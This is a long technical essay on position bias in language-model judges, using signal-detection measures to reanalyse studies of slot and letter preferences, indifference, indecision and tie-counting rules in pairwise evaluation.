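To test whether b changes with difficulty, the analyst has to estimate p1 and p2 separately for easy and hard pairs. If b is constant, z(p1) + z(p2) is the same for both, while z(p1) − z(p2) is smaller for hard pairs. A reversal of the favoured slot is the clearest sign that b has changed, because p1 + p2 is above 1 when b is positive and below 1 when b is negative, whatever d' is. A change in the size of b is weaker evidence, because b is measured in units of the judge's noise, so the same preference for a slot gives a smaller b on pairs where the noise is greater.

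### How b changes with the task

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, published the accuracies needed for this test. Five models chose between a correct and a plausible but wrong answer to 7,609 Italian reading questions, with and without the passage that contained the answer. They also compared 14,346 pairs of long answers from WebGPT, a dataset with human quality scores, and 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. In each of the Reddit pairs, known as Winning Arguments, one reply had persuaded the original poster and a similar one had not. Applying the two-order formula to the published accuracies gives these values of b:

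| Judge | Questions with passage | Questions without passage | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.24 | −0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +0.07 | +0.22 | +0.42 | −0.67 |
| Gemini 2 | +0.06 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| Phi-4-14B | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.39 | −0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.27 | too many invalid replies | +0.65 | −0.46 |

Labruna and colleagues conclude that position bias is nearly absent when the answer is clear and grows as the answer becomes doubtful. Bias was nearly absent on clear answers for every model except Llama, and a constant b whose effect is hidden by easy questions does not explain this. With the passage, Gemma's d' was 1.92. At that d', its WebGPT b of 0.24 would still have produced an accuracy gap of 7 to 8 points between the two orders, but the actual gap was 1.1 points.

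The second half is less certain. Removing the passage cut Gemma's d' to 0.66 but hardly changed its b. Gemini 1.5's bias shifted further toward the first slot, while the biases of Gemini 2 and Phi-4 shifted to the second. The kind of material seems to matter more than the difficulty. Discriminability was low on both WebGPT and Winning Arguments, yet four of the five models favoured the first slot on WebGPT and all five favoured the second on Winning Arguments. Labruna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have learned a convention of online debate in which the stronger argument often comes later as a rebuttal.

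They also tried the Italian questions with two irrelevant answers, so neither was right. Gemma picked the first answer about 41% of the time in either order, which gives a b of −0.23. The questions and instructions were the same as in the condition without the passage, where Gemma's b was +0.05, so the change must come from the answers. The other four models gave hundreds or thousands of invalid replies. Gemma's shift fits a pattern in *Fragile Preferences* (2025), where models tended to favour earlier options when all were good and later ones when all were poor.

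GPT-4o-mini's position bias has also reversed between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the model chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the second slot in both orders 273 times and the first slot in both orders 27 times on SummEval, a set of summaries. The studies used different prompts and tasks, so the comparison does not identify the cause, but correcting one study's verdicts with a b estimated from the other would have made them worse.

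### How b changes with the wording

Wei and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the pairs the same. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo with each of 18 prompt templates from published papers, 8 for comparing summaries and 10 for comparing chatbot replies. They measured position bias as the imbalance p1 + p2 − 1. Changing the template could make the same model favour the other slot, and two models could favour opposite slots under the same template. They therefore define a judge as a model together with a template, and a value of b applies to that combination.

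They also found that more accurate judges had less position bias. Part of this correlation follows from how they defined accuracy. They counted a verdict as accurate only if the judge was right in both orders, and a judge that strongly favors one slot will get many pairs wrong in one of the orders.

Telling a model to ignore position does not reliably help. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added an instruction not to favour answers because of their position, greater length or label. The consistency of verdicts across layouts, averaged over three test sets, fell in five of six models. For Qwen-14B, the kappa for this consistency dropped from 0.29 to 0.16.

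### The letter and the slot

Most prompts call the first answer A and the second B. Swapping the answers normally leaves the letters in place, so a judge that favours the letter B looks the same as one that favours the second slot. Li and colleagues report no consensus on which preference is stronger.

An analyst can separate the effect of position from the effect of the letters by showing each pair in both orders with the first slot labeled A, then in both orders with it labeled B. Let s be the lean toward the first slot and l the lean toward the letter A. If the two simply add, b is s + l when A comes first and s − l when B comes first. The average of these two values is s, and half their difference is l. Suppose b is −0.5 with A first and +0.3 with B first. Then s is −0.1 and l is −0.4, so most of the apparent preference for the second slot when A came first was a preference for the letter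 B.

Li and colleagues use these layouts to adjust a judge's probabilities so that its verdicts agree across layouts, without needing to know the correct answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.27 when they enforced agreement after either a "position swap" or a "label swap" alone, and to 0.32 when they enforced both. These gains do not measure s and l. In the "label swap", an answer that was A on the first line becomes B on the second, so its letter and its slot both change.

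An earlier and simpler experiment did isolate a preference for a letter. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 whether snippets of film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model got 100% of the positive snippets right but only 15% of the negative ones. When they swapped the two words, the model favoured "(B) Negative", so a preference for positive answers didn't explain the result. The model still favoured B when they moved it to the top line, so a preference for the last option didn't explain it either.

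Replacing the letters with P for positive and N for negative brought accuracy to 75% on positive snippets and 96% on negative ones, raising the average of the two classes from 57.5% to 85.5%. The remaining errors leaned toward "Negative", which was on the second line. No run reversed the lines under the new letters, so this lean could come from the position, the letter N or the word itself.

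## Is a model that always picks the same slot indifferent?

A judge that picks the first slot in both orders may have no preference between the answers, or it may have a weak preference that its bias toward the first slot overrode. An analyst who scores this pattern as a tie assumes the judge is indifferent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue for that assumption at length in *Utility Engineering*, while *Fragile Preferences* reports that repeated sampling often reveals a preference in these cases.

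### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, showed them in pairs to 23 models, and required each model to reply "A" or "B" to say which state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

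To the pooled answers they fitted a model that gives each outcome x a bell curve of utility, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x):

P(x beats y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

The fitted model is the forced-choice model without position bias, except that noise can differ between outcomes. If a language model answers "A" every time in both orders, each outcome wins half of the pooled comparisons, so the two get equal fitted utilities.

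The researchers defend this treatment in Appendix G of the paper. Order effects were rarer in larger models and only occasional in the most capable ones. The remaining effects mostly ran in one direction. On a sample of uncertain pairs, GPT-4o often leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly toward "B", as one would expect if each model habitually used one letter as a placeholder. But the researchers define an uncertain pair as one where the model doesn't reliably pick the same outcome in both orders, so order effects are expected there.

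Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence is that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. They reason that averaging turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which would not improve the predictions unless it were close to the model's underlying preference.

They illustrate the idea with a choice between money and a car. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000, and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The contents therefore affected GPT-4o's choices, and the slot decided only the $3,000 case. The researchers conclude that always picking "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when the format forbids a tie.

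In an online discussion of the paper, a reader who had rerun some of the experiments proposed estimating the value of position too. Each outcome would enter the analysis twice, once as option A and once as option B, and the difference in utility between the two copies would measure the slot's value. The reader guessed that the slot would be worth a great deal of money, or many lives. The paper's first author replied that order effects represent indifference, much as a person with no preference might always pick "A".

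The reader then pointed out that the favoured slot can change from one question to the next, which complicates the proposal because the two copies might have to be "in the favoured slot" and "in the other slot". (An analyst would need separate data to identify the favoured slot, because otherwise every random flip would look like a bias.) The reader came to doubt whether the idea was worth pursuing, and found the argument about indifference sensible.

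### A judge that is undecided and guesses

Psychologists have a precise version of the indifference account. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) assumes, like the standard forced-choice model, that an observer responds to the difference between two noisy impressions, but it uses two cut-offs instead of one. For a judge comparing two answers, let D be how good the first answer looks minus how good the second looks. The judge finds the first answer better if D is above the upper cut-off, finds the second better if D is below the lower cut-off, and is undecided in between. An earlier paper, *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias*, calls this middle range an "indifference zone".

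If the format demands a choice, an undecided judge has to guess. Let g be the probability that it guesses "first". Then:

P(names first) = P(D above upper bound) + g × P(D between the bounds)

If the judge always guesses "first", g is 1 and the two terms add up to the probability that D is above the lower bound. Its choices are then exactly those of a judge that is never undecided and has a single criterion, shifted to the lower bound.

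The biased judge from the earlier examples has a d' of 1.25 and a b of 0.76. It names the first answer 95% of the time when the better answer is first and 45% of the time when the better answer is second. Now take a judge with the same d' that is undecided whenever D is between −1.07 and +1.07, and always answers "first" when undecided. When the better answer is first, this judge finds the first answer better in 55% of trials, finds the second better in 5%, and is undecided in 40%, so it names the first answer in 55% + 40% = 95% of trials. When the better answer is second, it names the first answer in 5% + 40% = 45% of trials. The two judges produce identical data, although the biased judge is never undecided.

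More data of the same kind would not help, because the match holds at every difference in quality. The evidence in Appendix G therefore fits both accounts. Suppose that GPT-4o is never undecided but gives option A a fixed bonus. At $3,000, the car and the money are close enough in value for the bonus to decide the choice, so "A" wins in both orders. At $1,000 and $10,000, the gap is larger than the bonus, so the better option wins in either position. GPT-4o would be truly indifferent at only one sum, and at nearby sums on either side it would have a preference that the bonus overrode.

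The improvement in fit has the same explanation. The utility model has no term for position, so in unaveraged data a bonus for slot A acts as noise that the model can't predict. Averaging the two orders cancels most of the bonus, whether or not the judge was undecided. A fairer test of the indifference account would compare the averaged fit with the fit of a model that keeps the orders separate and adds a position term, as the reader's proposal would have done. If that model fit just as well, the improvement from averaging would no longer be evidence of indifference, though GPT-4o could still have been undecided on some pairs.

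### What the choice of account changes

The two accounts are no longer identical if an undecided judge sometimes guesses "first" and sometimes "second". Suppose the undecided judge above tosses a fair coin. It then names the better answer in 55% + 20% = 75% of trials in either order. The standard formulas give a b of zero, which is right in that the judge favours neither slot, but they give a d' of 0.95 instead of 1.25 because they treat some of the guessing as poor discrimination.

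The same problem arises with human data. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reports that the indecision model and the shifted-criterion model fit forced-choice data equally well but give meaningfully different estimates of what observers can perceive. In an example from García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, observers compared the lengths of a vertical and a horizontal line. Orientation is known to affect perceived length. The forced-choice data are compatible with orientation having no effect if the analyst assumes that observers were sometimes undecided, but not if the analyst assumes they never were.

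If a judge guesses sometimes one slot and sometimes the other, its response curve can have a flat stretch in the middle when the pairs cover a wide range of differences. *Stuck on a Plateau?* describes this pattern in judgments of which of two signals came first, where observers guess at all the small time differences. The height of the flat stretch depends on how often they guess each way. A judge that always guesses the same slot, the kind Appendix G describes, does not produce this flat stretch.

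Psychologists disagree about which account describes people better. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* finds support for the indecision model in experiments that let observers say they were undecided. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* reports the opposite. Across 19 data sets with a significant bias, the shifted criterion scored better than the indecision model in 18 and better than a simplified indecision model in all 19. The comparison used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. The indecision model has more parameters, so it would score worse whenever the two fitted about equally well. Its worse scores therefore do not show that the observers were never undecided.

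Both accounts can also be true of one observer. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed an experiment in which three people looked for a faint pattern in one of two intervals and could answer "undecided". All three used that answer, mostly when the pattern was very faint. Yet one still favoured one interval, another favoured the other, and the third favoured neither.

### Preferences hidden by a same-slot verdict

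Forced choices can test whether a judge is indifferent in the strict sense, meaning that it registers no difference between the answers. Such a judge would pick the first slot equally often whichever answer was in it. A judge that picks the first slot more often when a particular answer is there has some preference for that answer.

Temperature 0 can hide a preference between the options, because the model gives its most probable reply every time. If the probability of "A" is 60% in one order and 90% in the other, the reply is "A" in both. At temperature 1 the model gives each reply about as often as its probability, so repeated calls reveal the difference. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary use this in *Fragile Preferences* to sort pairs into three kinds. A preference is robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0 and wins more than half of the calls at temperature 1. If the winning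 option changes with the order at temperature 0, the preference is fragile when one option still wins more than half of the calls at temperature 1, and the model counts as indifferent when the options split those calls evenly.

A model that always picks the same slot may still have a fragile preference, one that its position bias hides. Suppose option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a boost of 0.2. Without noise, the model always picks the first option, because a wins when it is first (5.2 against 5.1) and so does b (5.3 against 5). If a random amount drawn uniformly between −0.4 and +0.4 is added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when it is first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it is first. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the calls, which reveals the preference that the boost had hidden.

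To test real models, the researchers asked three older, small ones (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) which of two colours was better for a child's room. Each model compared four pairs, ranging from "Ideal" colours to "Harsh" ones, and the researchers had chosen pairs with no consistent winner. At temperature 0, every model picked the same slot at least 98% of the time on every pair. At temperature 1, with 600 calls per pair, one colour won significantly more often in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and pair. The published p-values match a one-sided test. A two-sided test is more appropriate when either colour might win, and it reduces the count to 7.

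Most of the margins were small, with the winner chosen in 53% to 56% of calls, but a strong slot effect can make a preference look smaller than it is. Llama 3 8B preferred hot pink to burgundy in 65% of calls and picked the second slot in 84%. These figures imply that it chose hot pink about 31% of the time when it was first and 99% of the time when it was second. The two-order formulas then give a d' of about 1.3, as high as the biased judge's, and a b of about −1.4. The d' is a rough estimate because 99% is so close to the limit of 100%, but the model was far from indifferent between the two colors.

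An even split is weaker evidence, because the slot effect may be strong enough to hide a preference even at temperature 1. In a parallel test with resumes, one resume won significantly more often in 5 of 12 cases. GPT-4o-mini split its choices exactly 50–50 between the two resumes in the best tier. But in comparisons of the best resumes across four professions, it picked the first one in 100% of calls at temperature 1, and a judge that always picks the first slot will split its choices evenly whatever it prefers. Repeated sampling can therefore reject strict indifference more easily than it can confirm it.

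For a one-letter reply, an analyst can often read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from hundreds of calls. The reader who proposed a position term did this for GPT-4o-mini's choice between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. The model gave "B" a probability of 68% when B was the money and 99.999% when B was the life. At temperature 0 this pair would count as a flip, but the probabilities imply both a strong preference for saving the life (a d' of about 2.7) and a strong lean toward "B". The numbers were not stable, though. The paper's first author got more than 95% for saving the life from the same prompt, and when the reader tried again, the results switched between about 60% for the money and 90% for the life.

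Preferences like these show that a same-slot verdict can hide usable information about which option a model favours, but they don't rule out that the model was sometimes undecided. A judge with an indifference zone also favours the better option over many calls, because noise pushes D past the bound on that side more often than past the other bound. The undecided judge in the earlier example picks the better answer 75% of the time over both orders, the same rate as the biased judge. The experiment also measured preference rather than accuracy, because colours have no correct answer.

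### A placeholder that depends on quality

In *Fragile Preferences*, the slot a model defaults to depends on what the options are, which should not happen if always picking A simply meant that the model had no preference. The table gives the share of calls at temperature 1 in which each model picked the first colour. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger and newer model, was added later to check that the pattern was not limited to small models.

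| Model | Ideal colours | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

All four models favoured the first slot for the best colours and the second slot for the worst. The three smaller models did the same with resumes. GPT-4o-mini picked the first resume every time in the best tier and never in the weakest.

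This is evidence against a fixed placeholder, but an undecided judge could still guess "first" when both options are good and "second" when both are poor, just as a criterion could shift with quality. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary suggest that a model may instead compare each option with a baseline learned in training and exaggerate the difference. If it exaggerates more for the first option, a good option gains from being first and a poor one loses. The order would then change how good the options look, and the flip would be neither a guess nor a fixed bonus for a slot. They say it is unclear how to extend the idea to choices among three options, where GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one.

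### Offering "equal" as an answer

The most direct test is to give the judge a "no preference" option. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana tested this kind of option on simulated observers whose bounds they knew. They recovered the bounds well when "undecided" was a third answer, but very poorly from the same number of forced-choice trials.

Adding the third answer helps because the two accounts predict different changes in the verdicts. If an undecided judge has been using "first" as a placeholder, only its "first" verdicts should change to "equal". A judge with a shifted criterion might also call close cases equal, but it would judge closeness relative to that criterion, so some verdicts of both kinds would change to "equal" and it would still favor the first slot. The table shows these predictions for the two judges that were indistinguishable under forced choice, assuming that the biased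 judge answers "equal" when D is within 0.5 of its criterion.

| | Names first | Says "equal" | Names second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better answer first** | | | |
| Either judge, forced choice | 95% | n/a | 5% |
| Undecided judge | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Biased judge | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| **Better answer second** | | | |
| Either judge, forced choice | 45% | n/a | 55% |
| Undecided judge | 5% | 40% | 55% |
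| Biased judge | 32% | 27% | 41% |

The test assumes that offering "equal" does not change how the judge compares the answers. That may be false for a language model, since the extra option changes the prompt.

Nemotron, DeepSeek and Qwen leaned toward a slot even though they could declare a tie, so they were not choosing that slot because the format ruled out ties. But this may not apply to GPT-4o, and a judge can have both an indifference zone and a lean toward one slot.

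Other models say they have no preference even when the prompt tells them to choose. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude to pick between two job candidates with the same characteristics listed in different orders. Claude declined every time, saying it could not make a meaningful distinction, and ChatGPT sometimes declined too.

The closest test for GPT-4o is in *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which revisited the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o compared lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced a preference, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale but chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on the five-point scale.

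This supports indifference up to a point, since GPT-4o called the options equal when it was allowed to. However, Khan and colleagues compared every pair in both directions and averaged the results, so a constant bias toward one slot can't explain the ranking on the four-point scale. The forced answers seem to have contained a slight preference that the "No preference" option hid. GPT-4o may have an indifference zone wide enough to include that preference, or it may have learned that "equal" is the proper answer to a question about the worth of human lives. A choice between a car and $3,000 would be a better test, because no such norm applies.

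*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then through 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values. In one version the models had to choose, and in another they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". In the abstract comparisons, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time when they were available.

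Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers and checked how well each model's abstract ranking of the values matched the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons, the match improved. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, which suggests that the neutral answers had removed comparisons where the preference was weak. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models had hardly any decisive choices left, so their rankings are noisy. Even so, the forced choices had carried information about the models' values that was lost once the models could decline to choose. The researchers did not report whether neutral answers fell on the same comparisons as flips, and "Depends" can mean that a question lacks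 context rather than that the model is indifferent.

### Telling the judge how to break ties

An analyst could also keep the forced choice and add an instruction such as "if the two are equal, answer with the second". The undecided judge would then name the first answer 55% of the time instead of 95% when the better answer is first, and 5% instead of 45% when it is second. A judge that is never undecided should ignore the instruction. But the instruction might move such a judge's criterion toward the second slot, and a shift in b from +0.76 to −0.76 would produce the same percentages.

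Telling the judge to pick at random when the answers are equal would be more informative. The undecided judge would then be right 75% of the time in either order, while a biased judge that responded by no longer favouring either slot would be right 81% of the time. The difference is small, and the test works only if the model actually randomises and the instruction doesn't affect its discriminability.

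Another approach is to create pairs for which the right answer is indifference. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a design that could be adapted for this. The prompt describes a user and states that this user is indifferent between two kinds of option, such as vivid and muted finishes. With the description and options unchanged, the language model has to report the stated preference, choose an option for the user, or choose with "indifferent" as an extra answer. The forced choice would show which slot a model picks when it has been told that there is no preference. If GPT-4o picked "A" there and also on its ordinary flips, that would support the placeholder account. If it picked "B" or alternated, "always A" would be unlikely to be its way of expressing indifference.

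### More than one ranking

Both accounts assume that a model has a single ranking of the options, which is disturbed by noise and position. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model's answers often come from several internally consistent rankings, with different calls using different rankings. If two opposed rankings are equally common, the model's choices between a pair of options can split 50–50 even though it has a definite preference on every call.

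Their evidence is that models' preferences are sometimes circular. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, including jokes, city populations and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, the preferences were more inconsistent than a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item would allow. The statistical model in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes, but it can't produce truly circular preferences either. Mazeika and colleagues found such circles in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from their largest models, so the problem may be less common in more capable models.

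Position bias alone can't explain circular preferences in data averaged over both orders, since a constant bonus for one slot helps each item equally. Chawla and colleagues also found inconsistencies when they held the order fixed, but that check is less convincing because a constant bonus can then produce circles. Suppose X, Y and Z are worth 1, 2 and 3, the first slot adds 1.5, and the items always appear in alphabetical order. Then X beats Y (2.5 against 2), Y beats Z (3.5 against 3), and Z beats X (3 against 2.5), although the model has only one ranking.

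On the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues needed only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B but nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Their model also allows for random picks, because language models facing hard ethical choices sometimes describe their choices as random. It has no term for position, so it predicts the same split between two items in either order and does not by itself explain why a language model would pick the same slot both times. To explain that, the order of the options would have to influence which ranking the language model draws on, which the researchers did not test.

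## What is lost when a flipped verdict is counted as a tie?

Evaluators who show every pair of answers in both orders usually declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times, and record a tie otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this rule first among its remedies for position bias and describes it as eliminating the bias at double the cost. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which uses GPT-5.1 to compare systems that look up documents before answering, also counts inconsistent pairs as ties.

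Counting a flipped verdict as a tie needs no answer key and only one extra call per pair, and it treats both answers alike. It also produces few false winners. The biased judge from the earlier examples (a d' of 1.25 and a b of 0.76) picks the worse answer 45% of the time when that answer comes first, but picks it in both orders for only about 2% of pairs. It picks the better answer in both orders for 52%, so about 96% of the declared winners are right. Real judges can do nearly as well. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four models compared passages by their relevance to a search query. With ties excluded, accuracy was above 85% for every model and reached 93% for one.

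Counting flipped verdicts as ties leaves 46% of the biased judge's pairs without a winner. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, had five models compare edited images. Swapping the order of the images reversed up to 60.9% of the decisions, while repeating a query in the same order reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%. For the judge with the most reversals, the rule would leave a winner on at most four pairs in ten. Most of the ties would come from the order of the images, so repeating the same query would not remove them.

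### How a difference becomes a tie

Suppose a judge has no noise. Let q be how much better one answer looks than the other, and let b be the bonus an answer gets for being first, in the same units. The better answer leads by q + b when it is first and by q − b when it is second, so it wins both times only if q is larger than b. A bonus for the second slot works the same way. Counting flipped verdicts as ties therefore turns every difference smaller than b into a tie, however clearly the judge perceives it.

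Suppose the judge scores answers out of 10 and adds one point to whichever comes first. Answers worth 7.0 and 7.8 count as a tie because whichever comes first wins, while an answer worth 8.2 beats one worth 7.0 in either order. If the true differences follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of one point, 68% of pairs count as ties.

With noise, some small differences still produce a winner. Evaluators commonly give each side half a point for a tie. The better answer's expected score is then:

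score = ½ [Φ(d'/√2 + b) + Φ(d'/√2 − b)]

Scoring a flipped verdict as half a point gives the judge's accuracy averaged over the two orders. A win rate is therefore the same whether an evaluator counts flips as half-point ties or averages the verdicts. Calling flips ties matters when the evaluator drops the ties, needs a decision on each pair, or presents the ties as evidence that the answers were equally good.

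This average stays above one half whenever d' is positive, but bias shrinks it toward one half, which makes the difference between the systems harder to detect. If d' is 1.25 on every pair and verdicts are independent, an evaluator needs about 1.5 times as many pairs to detect the better system when b is 0.76 as when there is no bias, about 4 times as many when b is 1.5, and more than 70 times as many when b is 3.

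A judge's stated confidence does not reliably show which ties hide a preference. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the models' confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders on about three-quarters of the tied pairs, even though the two verdicts contradicted each other. That does not look like indecision, but confidence was also almost the same for right and wrong verdicts, so it may carry little information.

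### When rankings survive

If b is the same for every pair, the expected score rises steadily with d'. Given enough pairs, a system that beats a common opponent by a larger margin will still rank higher.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) give the best evidence that this can work in practice. They had six models compare 200 school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and all its inconsistent verdicts favoured the text shown first. Even so, the ranking built from its verdicts correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, but its ranking's correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

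Brocai and Becker explain this by pointing out that verdicts flip more often on close pairs. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 46% of the most distant quarter. A wrong or missing verdict on a close pair does little harm to a ranking, because the two texts belong near each other anyway. Across six models and two sets of texts, ranking quality correlated strongly with consistency on distant pairs (0.90) and less with overall consistency (0.56, not statistically significant).

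Brocai and Becker read the flips on close pairs as indecision, but a judge that gives a constant bonus to whichever text comes first would produce the same pattern. Their result also depends on having many texts spread over a wide range, so that each text's rank is based on many comparisons. A developer choosing between two similar versions of one model has only close pairs. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that Gemma-3-4B cannot sort the middle of the field and that close pairs will matter more as systems converge.

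A ranking can be wrong when b differs between pairs. Suppose system X is better than system Y on 60% of tasks and worse on the other 40%, with a d' of 1.25 in both cases. An unbiased judge gives X a score of 56%. If b is instead 1.5 on the tasks where X is better and zero on the rest, X's score falls from 81% to 63% on the first group and stays at 19% on the second, so its total falls to 45%. Y then ranks first, even though the judge sees every pair in both orders and X still scores above 50% on the tasks where it is better and below 50% on the others.

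Position bias varies in ways that could cause this. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests judges in several languages, using a position score that is positive when they favour the first slot. The score was +0.20 to +0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, but only +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. It also ranged from +0.06 for judgments of naturalness to +0.20 for relevance. Part of this variation may reflect how easily the judges could tell the answers apart, since the same b produces a smaller imbalance on easy pairs. But a system that is strong in English and weak in Hindi could still lose ground to one with the opposite strengths.

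Tie rates are also hard to compare between judges or conditions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared replies that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the replies changed their verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the most consistent judge. The average was 28.9% when the replies disclosed the advertising and 33.9% when they did not. An evaluator who counted these changes as ties would find more ties without disclosure, but could not conclude from this that the replies were closer in quality.

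### A locked letter looks like a balanced view

Studies of models' values also average over two option orders, and a tie there can be mistaken for a finding about the model. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, such as a choice between fairness and the greatest total benefit. The models had to reply with one letter. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, with the options' letters swapped in half of the calls.

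The researchers summarised the replies with an index of how consistently a model chooses the same option on a dilemma. For each dilemma, they took the share of replies that chose a given option, measured its distance from 0.5, and doubled it. They then averaged the results over all the dilemmas. The index is 1 for a model that always chooses the same option on each dilemma and 0 for one whose replies split evenly on every dilemma.

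A model that always replies "B" scores 0.5 on every dilemma, the same as a neutral model. It would likewise get equal utilities in *Utility Engineering*. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" in all 20 calls under both assignments of the letters.

Won and colleagues therefore counted a dilemma as locked if a model's most common letter was the same under both assignments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. These three models also had the lowest index values.

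Some locks will occur by chance. If a neutral model's replies are fair coin tosses, A is the more common letter in 41.2% of sets of 20 replies, B in another 41.2%, and the rest are even splits. The same letter leads in both sets with probability 2 × 0.412², or 0.339, which is about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 locks and Opus's 11 are more than chance would usually produce, but Sonnet's 9 could be luck (p ≈ 0.12).

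Across the nine models, the index and the share of locked dilemmas had a correlation of −0.986. This is less impressive than it sounds because both numbers come from the same replies. A locked dilemma usually has a nearly even split and adds almost nothing to the index, so the index can hardly exceed 1 minus the locked share. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on remeasuring the three models under other conditions.

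| Model | Condition | Index | Share of dilemmas locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Subscription command-line program | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| | Direct access | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| | Reasoning enabled | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Subscription command-line program | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| | Direct access | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| | Reasoning enabled | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Agent program with a small output budget | 0.06 | 1.00 |
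| | Reasoning enabled | 0.63 | 0.22 |

On the first measurement, DeepSeek looked neutral about everything. When given room to reason, it showed clear preferences on many of the same dilemmas. It may have been undecided at first and formed these preferences while reasoning, and Won and colleagues do not claim that the later measurement shows its true view. Either way, an auditor who reported the 0.06 as neutrality would have been reporting a result that reflected the access program as much as the model.

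Reasoning explains only part of the rise in Opus's index. Most of the rise came with the move to direct access, before the researchers turned reasoning on. A later model, Claude Opus 5, was locked on at most one dilemma in English at every effort setting, including two settings where it did no visible reasoning.

### Flaws found in one order only

*Tampered ML*, the test with planted flaws in research designs, has an answer key, so it can show how often a tie hides a real difference. It contains 1,858 pairs, and the median flaw changes only about 2% of the text. A model counts as correct on a pair only if it picks the original in both orders, and the researchers also report accuracy for single presentations.

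Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. On 871 pairs (47%), it was right in exactly one order, and the tie rule would record all of these as ties. Its explanation identified the flaw in 92% of these cases, so the rule would discard about as many pairs on which Opus 4.6 had found the flaw as it would keep as correct wins.

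Across 19 models and 8,781 such cases, 85.5% of the explanations identified the planted flaw and gave the right reason. Another 14.4% pointed to the altered detail but gave a different reason, and only 8 explanations reported no flaw. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first.

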